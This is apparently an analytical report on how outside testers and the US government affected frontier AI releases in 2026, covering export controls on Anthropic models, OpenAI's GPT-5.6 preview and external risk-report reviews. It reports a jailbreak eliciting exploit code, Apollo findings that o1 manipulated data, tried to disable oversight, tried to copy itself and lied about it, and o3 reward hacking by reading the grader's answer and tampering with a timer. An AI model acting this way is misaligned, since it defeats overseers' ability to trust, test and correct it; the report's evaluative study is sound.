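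OpenAI had reasons besides caution to show restraint publicly when it did. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Technology executives, including Brockman, were due at the White House the day after the announcement, the same day as OpenAI's annual developer conference. But OpenAI also gave up a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product within weeks, and had to admit that the model was more deceptive than the one its customers already had. By early December it had launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the cancellation delayed the next upgrade by about two months at most.

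## What changed when the US government intervened in releases in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves decided to hold back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview. The US government intervened twice in June 2026. It first imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after launch. Two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before any wider release.

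In the Anthropic case, a frontier model came off the market partly because of an outside finding, which also led to a new safeguard. The government acted on that finding after launch, so the case is a comparison for pre-deployment testing rather than an example of it. The government acted before GPT-5.6 launched, but nobody has publicly tied its request to a particular test result.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June to 1 July

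On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work in Project Glasswing.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and the company's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic cited this work as evidence that the safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier model, and mentioned no changes made as a result.

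Researchers at Amazon found a narrower way past the safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic did not say when the researchers discovered the method, only that the government learned of their report before it acted.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, which would have included foreign testers such as UK AISI. Its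 other models stayed available.

Daily talks followed for two weeks. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 firms had had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in the month. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

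### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. It tried to reproduce the Amazon results with less capable models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

On 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and wrote that defenders use this level of capability every day. In a longer account on 30 June, it still called the work routine and defensive but disclosed that Fable 5 had also written the exploit demonstration.

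These comparisons come from Anthropic and cover only what the Amazon researchers obtained. They don't show what a more determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique. That matters because Anthropic describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic responded that the technique had worked only on borderline requests, which the safeguards block even though they are probably harmless, and had not exposed any capability unique to a Mythos-class model.

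The government gave much less detail. Anthropic said that the letter did not specify the security concern and that, by the evening of 12 June, officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The press reported other reasons. Fatimah (2026) wrote in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the administration feared misuse by military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries. Engadget relayed reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government, and that officials worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5.

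These fears explain the scope of the order better than the jailbreak does. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards does not explain why the government also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected partners. A ban on foreign nationals also would not have stopped an American attacker from using the same technique. The Amazon report may have prompted the order without being the only reason for it.

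Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. In March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk after contract talks broke down over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use of its models. The dispute makes a political motive harder to rule out, although the administration soon asked OpenAI to limit a model too.

Anthropic objected more broadly to the government's standard that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall. It believes that no developer can currently prevent every such jailbreak, and that this standard would therefore stop new frontier models from launching at all. However, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it does so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

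### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company published no separate figure for reworded versions, which an attacker would probably try next.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch, and many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. Anthropic did not publish how many more legitimate requests the new classifier blocks.

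When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so a blocked user might still obtain what the Amazon researchers obtained unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it. If Anthropic was right about the severity, the change did little to reduce danger and made the product somewhat worse for programmers. The main benefit of the change, if the government was right, is that it closes a route to the stronger model's abilities.

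The finding more clearly influenced the safeguard here than in most cases. Anthropic thought the behaviour was harmless, so without the export controls it probably would not have blocked the behaviour this quickly and to its customers' detriment. By contrast, Anthropic had its own reasons to retrain Claude Opus 4.

CAISI, part of the department that imposed the controls, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Its verdict is public only through Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeated the phrase and attributed the account to Anthropic. The new classifier is therefore at level 2 of the evidence scale.

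Anthropic applied that verdict to both the original and the changed safeguards. Taken literally, this means CAISI also thought highly of the version the government had just forced off the market, and outsiders can't tell from it how much the new classifier helped. Still, government testers examined the changed safeguards before Fable 5 returned to the public, so the relaunch had a form of pre-deployment testing, even though the finding came too late for the original launch.

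### What persuaded the government

Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing its national security concerns. Neither side has explained which step resolved those concerns. Wingrove and Metz wrote on 27 June that it was unclear what Anthropic had been required to do.

The new classifier is one plausible reason for Fable 5's return. It probably had less to do with the earlier return of Mythos 5, since Anthropic presented it as a safeguard for Fable 5. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. This suggests that who would use the model and how Anthropic would act in future also mattered. After the controls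 ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other US and foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to later models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with company staff working alongside the testers. It said it would share any safeguard it builds in response to a serious jailbreak for independent testing, and provide computing power for government research. These pledges about process could make future testing more useful, but they don't by themselves establish that any later model changed.

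Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also began drafting a common way to score jailbreaks. Their proposal has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
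- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain. It might score higher on ease, because Anthropic had described it as little more than a request to find and fix flaws. An agreed scale would have given both sides a shared list of questions before the government decided whether to act, but mixed scores like these would not necessarily have ended the argument.

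### GPT-5.6: a request before launch

On 25 June 2026, Axios reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI began the preview the next day with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company limited access at the government's request, after showing officials its plans and the models' capabilities. OpenAI added that it didn't want this arrangement to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and defenders who needed them. Altman told staff he agreed because he thought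 it was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information.

The public evidence suggests that the government acted out of caution about GPT-5.6's abilities rather than because the model failed a test. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and the government wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Lutnick also wanted all the relevant parts of the government to test and approve the model. The source did not mention a specific flaw that OpenAI had to fix.

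Test results give some support to the comparison with Mythos. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI also reported that Sol completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. That was more than Mythos Preview had achieved in either of the institute's tests.

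Other results were less alarming. The testing company Irregular rated Sol's offensive skills as equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly better. OpenAI placed the model below the "critical" level in its safety framework because Sol found bugs and parts of exploits in major browsers but could not build a complete working attack on its own.

UK AISI repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, which would have been a more specific reason for delay. OpenAI did not mention them when it announced the preview, and neither did the source who explained the request to Axios. Government officials may have known about the jailbreaks, but no public evidence connects them with the decision.

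### What had changed by 9 July

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. During the preview, CAISI did additional testing and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The source called the outcome a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that OpenAI neither needed nor received permission, and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

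Both descriptions may be partly right. The government had made a request of OpenAI, not issued a legal order. But two weeks earlier it had forced a competitor to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", as Fatimah reported.

OpenAI's accounts of the preview and the general release allow a limited comparison.

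| | Preview, 26 June | General release, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Around 20 companies | Public |
| OpenAI's rating of Sol's cyber capability | Below "critical" | Below "critical" |
| Automated search for universal jailbreaks | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Over 700,000 GPU hours |
| Outside red teaming | Continuing | All findings from four private organisations mitigated |
| UK AISI's jailbreaks | Not mentioned in the announcement | OpenAI had worked on fixes for those reported |

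Access is the only change that anyone has clearly attributed to the government. Some safeguards probably also improved during the preview, since private red teamers were still working. But they had started more than three weeks before it, and OpenAI did not date its fixes. Both documents give the same total for the automated search, which suggests that most of the search was complete before the preview began.

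OpenAI also wrote in July that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. That figure compares Sol with earlier models, so it isn't evidence of a change between June and July. Nextgov asked the company for more information but got no reply before publication. Its article, *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026), concluded that it was unclear whether OpenAI had altered the models at all.

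In a memo quoted by The Information before the preview began, Altman hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later", and OpenAI kept almost exactly to that schedule. So CAISI may have found nothing that required a change, or OpenAI may have resolved a serious new problem without a visible delay.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed his executive order on AI and security ten days before the government restricted Anthropic's models. The order, as published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

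The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers can give the government early access for up to 30 days, ask whether a model under development is covered, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that receive it next. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

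These provisions mainly concern what a model can do and who gets it first. The order does not call for tests of a model's safeguards or set out a procedure for asking a developer to fix a flaw. A developer could still make changes after seeing the government's assessment, but the most direct effect would be on early access, which also changed for GPT-5.6 while the government was still designing the framework.

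The ban on mandatory licensing has limits too. It applies only to what one section of the order authorises, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore impose export controls on Anthropic's models even though the new testing programme was voluntary. Declining to take part in the programme does not protect a developer's model from orders issued under those other laws.

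### Launches after the August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It reviewed the document the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

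The White House chose not to publish the framework, so most of what is known about it comes from the June order. In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios expected the framework to set rules for early access, including confidentiality and protection against theft by insiders. Sources told Axios that officials and companies had also discussed open-source models, but gave no details. It remained unclear which trusted partners would get early access, or whether any foreign governments would qualify.

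Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. It also adjusted its safety interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the accompanying updates as a response to customers' concerns. The split between public and restricted models is not evidence that the framework had an effect either, since Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same way in June.

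GPT-6 Astra followed two days later. Its limited first release resembles the sequence in the June order, and OpenAI had announced the slower schedule only four days after the White House finished the framework. But OpenAI gave internal reasons for slowing GPT-6 Astra and for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, and government testers reportedly asked for no changes to GPT-6 Astra. The framework could still have influenced the order in which customers got GPT-6 Astra, or led to requests that the government and the companies kept private.

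## Has outside review changed what developers publish about risk?

The US government's interventions in 2026 mainly affected who could use a model. Outside reviewers have had more effect on developers' documents, leading developers to add tests, rewrite arguments and correct mistakes. No such review appears to have led a developer to publicly change its conclusion about how dangerous a model is.

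### OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI tested whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to reach "High", a level of dangerous capability defined in its safety framework. It first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests. It then trained one version on web browsing and expert biology data, and another on hacking puzzles.

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review this method. The reviewers read a draft paper and non-public details of the training data, and questioned the paper's authors for an hour. The draft's results came from an older model, o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' advice, so the advice could affect the tests as well as the write-up.

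The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In October, METR (2025) published its own account of its 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the results on ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Fixed a version that had overestimated scores, and reran all the models |
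| Train the biology version on material more like ProtocolQA | Added procedures into which another model, o3, had inserted errors |
| Show how scores rise when the model gets more attempts | Published a plot |
| State what computing power, skills and data a poorly resourced attacker would have | Defined these assumptions in the paper |
| Separate refusals from inability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
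| Publish clear criteria for "High", and justify using ProtocolQA | Explained the value of ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

METR checked the published paper and counted the first five as implemented, which puts them at level 3 of the evidence scale. It counted the last as only partly addressed, but OpenAI listed it as implemented. That probably explains why METR counts eight of its 17 recommendations as implemented and OpenAI claimed nine.

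The disagreement concerns the card's main conclusion, that even the retrained versions stayed below "High". OpenAI first told METR that it decides this through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see the scores but can't compare them with the thresholds.

### Why the rejected advice matters

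OpenAI also listed the three urgent recommendations it had declined, with its reasons:

- **Give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best answer.** OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest.
- **Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for "High", because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly.** OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same safety signal.
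- **Measure how far an open model could fill in answers that closed models refuse.** OpenAI's closed models already answered most of the harmless stand-in questions, so it thought the comparison would reveal little.

When OpenAI thanked its red teamers for "several quantitative evaluations" of GPT-4o, readers could not tell how much of their advice it had ignored. For gpt-oss, readers know that OpenAI acted on half of the advice, and they can look for each adopted change in the paper. METR could also dispute a specific entry, which would have been difficult if OpenAI had only thanked it in general terms.

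Readers can also judge the reasons. The first is debatable, because OpenAI warned elsewhere in the same card that better ways to draw out the model's abilities could substantially raise its hacking scores. The second is more persuasive, but keeping ProtocolQA may also have made "High" harder to reach. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA.

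OpenAI gave no public reasons for declining the eight less urgent recommendations, although METR says OpenAI explained why it declined the ones METR had made. OpenAI had limited the review to improvements in measuring dangerous abilities that it could make within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise, so OpenAI's acceptance of much of the advice does not mean that METR endorsed the release.

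Some evidence of what the review changed is not public because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR's discussion of the missing criteria originally compared the published paper with an earlier draft, but OpenAI asked METR to remove that reference before publishing.

### METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic has published a series of reports on whether a model with wide access inside an organisation could sabotage the organisation's research, software or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. The reports cover what the model can do, whether it seems to have harmful aims, and how well staff and automated systems would notice misbehaviour.

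The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in public use. It concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it together with an internal review and an external one by METR.

METR began reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report in August and commented on successive drafts. An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones in the report. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. A significant issue was one that made a claim meaningfully less certain without affecting the overall conclusion. The total fell by 11, but METR also added some new issues between versions, so Anthropic may have resolved more than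 11.

One correction began when METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction mattered because Anthropic relied partly on the model's reasoning to detect bad intentions. A reviewer who had only read the draft would probably have missed the mistake.

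METR also influenced what Anthropic disclosed. METR agreed that Anthropic could keep some technical details secret, but recommended that it summarise the information it withheld about how its models differed. Anthropic added a description of what it had shared with METR.

Three significant disagreements remained in METR's published review. METR thought the model might conceal harmful aims without ever writing them down in its reasoning. It also thought the model might recognise safety tests and behave differently in them to a greater extent than Anthropic allowed for. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it judged some kinds of sabotage to be too complex for the model. METR still agreed that the risk was low, and Anthropic published a link to the review without asking for changes.

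These revisions are at level 3 because METR confirmed them, but METR depended on Anthropic for much of its information. It tried to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by publication, which revealed no substantial inconsistency.

### Two harder reviews in 2026

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 10 February 2026, after the model's launch. METR received an unredacted copy the next day, asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March. METR then published separate reviews of the two versions, so readers can see which objections the revision addressed.

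METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February version, lists two significant and six minor issues that METR later dropped. One significant issue was that Anthropic had focused on a single stage of training as the likely source of harmful aims, though these could also arise in other stages. The other was that Anthropic had not made clear which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

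In its review of the March version, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous aims. METR remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from Anthropic's tests. It knew of misbehaviour that those tests had not caught, and suspected there might be more.

METR also continued to object that Anthropic had ruled out dangerous abilities mainly by surveying 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could be improved enough within three months to replace an entry-level researcher. Five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, and METR worried that Anthropic's follow-up questions had pressured them.

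The same survey was also central to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which has a section on AI systems taking over research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that this section did not adequately support its conclusion. The lowest probability that employees could choose in the survey was "less than 50%", so even if they had all chosen it, the risk could still have been substantial.

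METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one of the five employees as a no, although that person had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR dropped this objection because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR had not yet seen the correction, so its review doesn't confirm that Anthropic made it. Summaries of the follow-up conversations had also eased METR's concern about pressure.

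METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion both times, but partly for reasons outside the reports. In March it said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the original report. A reviewer working before a launch would not have that record of public use.

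Anthropic's public report may also differ from what METR reviewed. METR (2026) expected the public version to come to resemble the 3 March document, though perhaps with different wording. METR therefore confirmed that Anthropic changed a draft, but not which changes Anthropic published.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review. It had let METR announce that the reviews were under way, though, so outsiders might have noticed if one never appeared. In the end, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about the model's training, and disclosed the change. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information.

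Outside review is not guaranteed for every risk report. Anthropic published another report in August 2026, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company's safety decisions, had the power to request an outside review. Mowshowitz noted in his blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so.

### What the change logs record

Some developers also revise system cards after publishing them. Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes at the front of the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. On 16 July 2025 it added a footnote and fixed the formatting. On 2 September it corrected the results of a test that used impossible programming tasks to study whether the models cheat.

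Anthropic had already published the correct numbers on 5 August, in an addendum for Opus 4.1. The original card stayed wrong for another four weeks, and for more than three months in all. In the log, Anthropic did not credit an outsider with finding the error.

The log for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card has four entries from February and March 2026. They include reductions in four benchmark scores, none larger than a quarter of a percentage point. Three of the reductions came from better detection of cheating, which flagged answers the model had obtained in unintended ways.

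A wording change recorded in the same log may matter more. The card first said Anthropic had promised to write sabotage reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", to match the promise it had made in the Opus 4.5 card. The corrected wording is narrower, and few readers would have noticed the added word without the log.

OpenAI's early cards are harder to follow. For example, OpenAI added Shane Jones's Morse code discovery to the GPT-4 card without dating the change, and the two editions of the GPT-4o card contain conflicting scores. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced a correction to a published card in response to outside criticism. Critics have also complained that Google published some cards late.

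Outsiders are poorly placed to find errors in published test results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 such results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, about half the time their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of those differences probably come from running the test in different ways, but developers seldom publish enough detail for anyone to check.

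### Corrections, additions and changed conclusions

Corrections are the most common kind of revision in these cards and risk reports. Most of the corrections that developers have explained came from their own checks.

| Kind of revision | How common | Examples | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | Several cases | Test results for Opus 4; four scores for Opus 4.6; Anthropic's answer about training pressure | METR's question led to the last; the change logs credit nobody outside |
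| Adding an outsider's result after publication | One clear case | The Morse code discovery in the GPT-4 card | OpenAI had not recruited Jones to test the model |
| Changing a risk conclusion | None | None | METR disputed the reasoning but agreed with Anthropic's conclusions |

Late additions are rare partly because developers often include testers' results from the start, as Anthropic did with Apollo's findings on Opus 4. Other testers publish separately. Many of the changes METR got Anthropic to make don't fit any of the three kinds, because the company improved its argument but kept its conclusion.

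METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions, so the fact that they didn't change is weak evidence that reviewers lack influence. It is also weak evidence that a developer would back down if a reviewer disagreed. The three Anthropic reviews covered models already in use, so a finding of serious risk would have raised the question of withdrawing a product, but METR made no such finding.

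## When did a model launch unchanged despite published findings?

METR's reviews led Anthropic to rewrite parts of its risk reports, but outside tests of a model often have no visible effect. In those cases, the results appear on launch day or weeks later, and neither the tester nor the developer reports any change because of them.

Some of these results were reassuring and gave the developer little reason to change anything. In more worrying cases, testers found that a model deceived people, cheated on its tasks or could break into a well-defended network, and the developer released it anyway, sometimes for a good reason. All of these findings are at level 1 of the evidence scale because nobody has publicly linked a change to any of them.

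### Reassuring results

The American and British institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards, and compared it with similar models already in use. The American institute found that the upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. A model about as good at hacking as its competitors adds little new danger, so this part of the report gave Anthropic no reason to hold it back.

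They published their joint test of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, about two weeks after the model's release. It covered the same subjects except safeguards. o1 solved 45% of the 40 hacking challenges, again compared with 35% for the best comparison model, and it solved three cryptography problems that none of the others could. This was a real increase, but OpenAI had rated o1's cyber risk "low" in its own tests, the bottom level of its safety framework at the time. The framework allowed OpenAI to release any model rated "medium" or below with safeguards in place.

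METR published its assessment of GPT-5 on launch day in August 2025. It had examined whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, copy itself and survive without human help, or sabotage an AI company. Its main measure was the time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, up from about an hour and a half for o3. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of the three ways, because those would require much longer stretches of independent work.

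METR had some reservations, because GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and METR's conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's assurances about how it had trained the model. But METR did not ask OpenAI to change the model, and there was no obvious change to make.

### Jailbreaks, scheming and cheating

The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less reassuring about safeguards. The American institute found that most of the publicly available jailbreaks it tried got the model to give answers it should have refused. The British institute could also routinely get past the safeguards. Both noted that other AI systems had the same weakness.

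Anthropic mentioned the joint testing in its launch announcement and said that the model could stay under AI Safety Level 2, the company's standard protections at the time. It announced no fix for the jailbreaks. Its safety framework required strong resistance to jailbreaks only for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, and Anthropic had concluded that this model could not. This position is coherent, since a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have, but it makes the decision depend entirely on the developer's capability tests being right.

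Apollo Research's findings on o1 appeared in the model's system card in December 2024. Apollo used simulations like those it later ran on Claude Opus 4.

| Situation | What o1 did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| It had a different goal from its user | Manipulated data to advance its own goal | 19% |
| It expected to be shut down for pursuing its goal | Tried to switch off an oversight mechanism | 5% |
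| It read that a new model would replace it | Tried to copy itself elsewhere | 2% |
| Apollo asked about the data manipulation afterwards | Denied it or gave a false explanation | 99% |

The second and third situations included a strong instruction to achieve the goal at all costs, but the first did not, so the 19% is harder to dismiss as the result of an extreme prompt.

Apollo nevertheless thought that o1 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way, because the model was not good enough at acting independently. It added that it had not designed its tests to measure that risk directly. OpenAI published the figures and reported no change to o1 in response. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo published joint work on training models not to take hidden actions. The training cut the rate of such actions in a version of o3 from 13% to 0.4%. The o1 findings may have helped motivate that work,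 but by then OpenAI had been selling o1 for months.

METR's report on o3 came out on launch day, 16 April 2025. METR had given the model tasks in software engineering and AI research and found that o3 tried to cheat the scoring in 1% to 2% of attempts, a behaviour known as reward hacking. In one task that asked for a fast program, o3 instead searched the computer's memory for the answer the grading program had already calculated, returned that answer, and interfered with the timer so that its program seemed faster than it was.

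The overall rate was low, but in a longer analysis that June, METR reported that o3 had cheated in about 30% of attempts at its AI research tasks and under 1% of attempts at its more general ones. One likely reason is that o3 could see much more of the scoring code in the research tasks.

OpenAI included METR's findings in o3's system card and launched the model. In March, it had already published research on its reasoning models cheating on programming tasks during training, with examples much like METR's. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it said it had trained the model to deceive users less, and that the share of deceptive answers had fallen from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5. OpenAI did not credit METR with this, and its own research would have been reason enough for the change.

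### The test on Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes tests of two of OpenAI's 2026 models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network represents that of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. A model has to break into it alone, planning the attack, carrying out many steps in sequence and recovering when one fails.

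UK AISI staff deliberately left a weak route for the model to find in their earlier networks, including the one that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April, but they left none in Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute expected the network to stay difficult for some time, but both Astra models solved it the first time they were tested on it.

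| Model | Public launch | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, so its score may understate what it can do.

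UK AISI was also struck by how the Astra models got in. Besides applying known techniques, they formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen a model do this in its simulations before.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the results don't show whether the models could avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. UK AISI noted that this could help or hinder an attacker, who would have less to search but fewer ways in.

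UK AISI also made a mistake in setting up the network, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models still had no passwords, but they effectively started in the position of an attacker who had already gained a foothold. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

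The institute ran all its tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a customer could get the public versions to do or whether those safeguards were adequate.

### Did the Zero Energy results affect either launch?

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Constantin. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November, so it had at most a week to respond to the first successful run and four days to respond to the last. That would be enough time to restrict access or delay the launch, but probably not to retrain the model.

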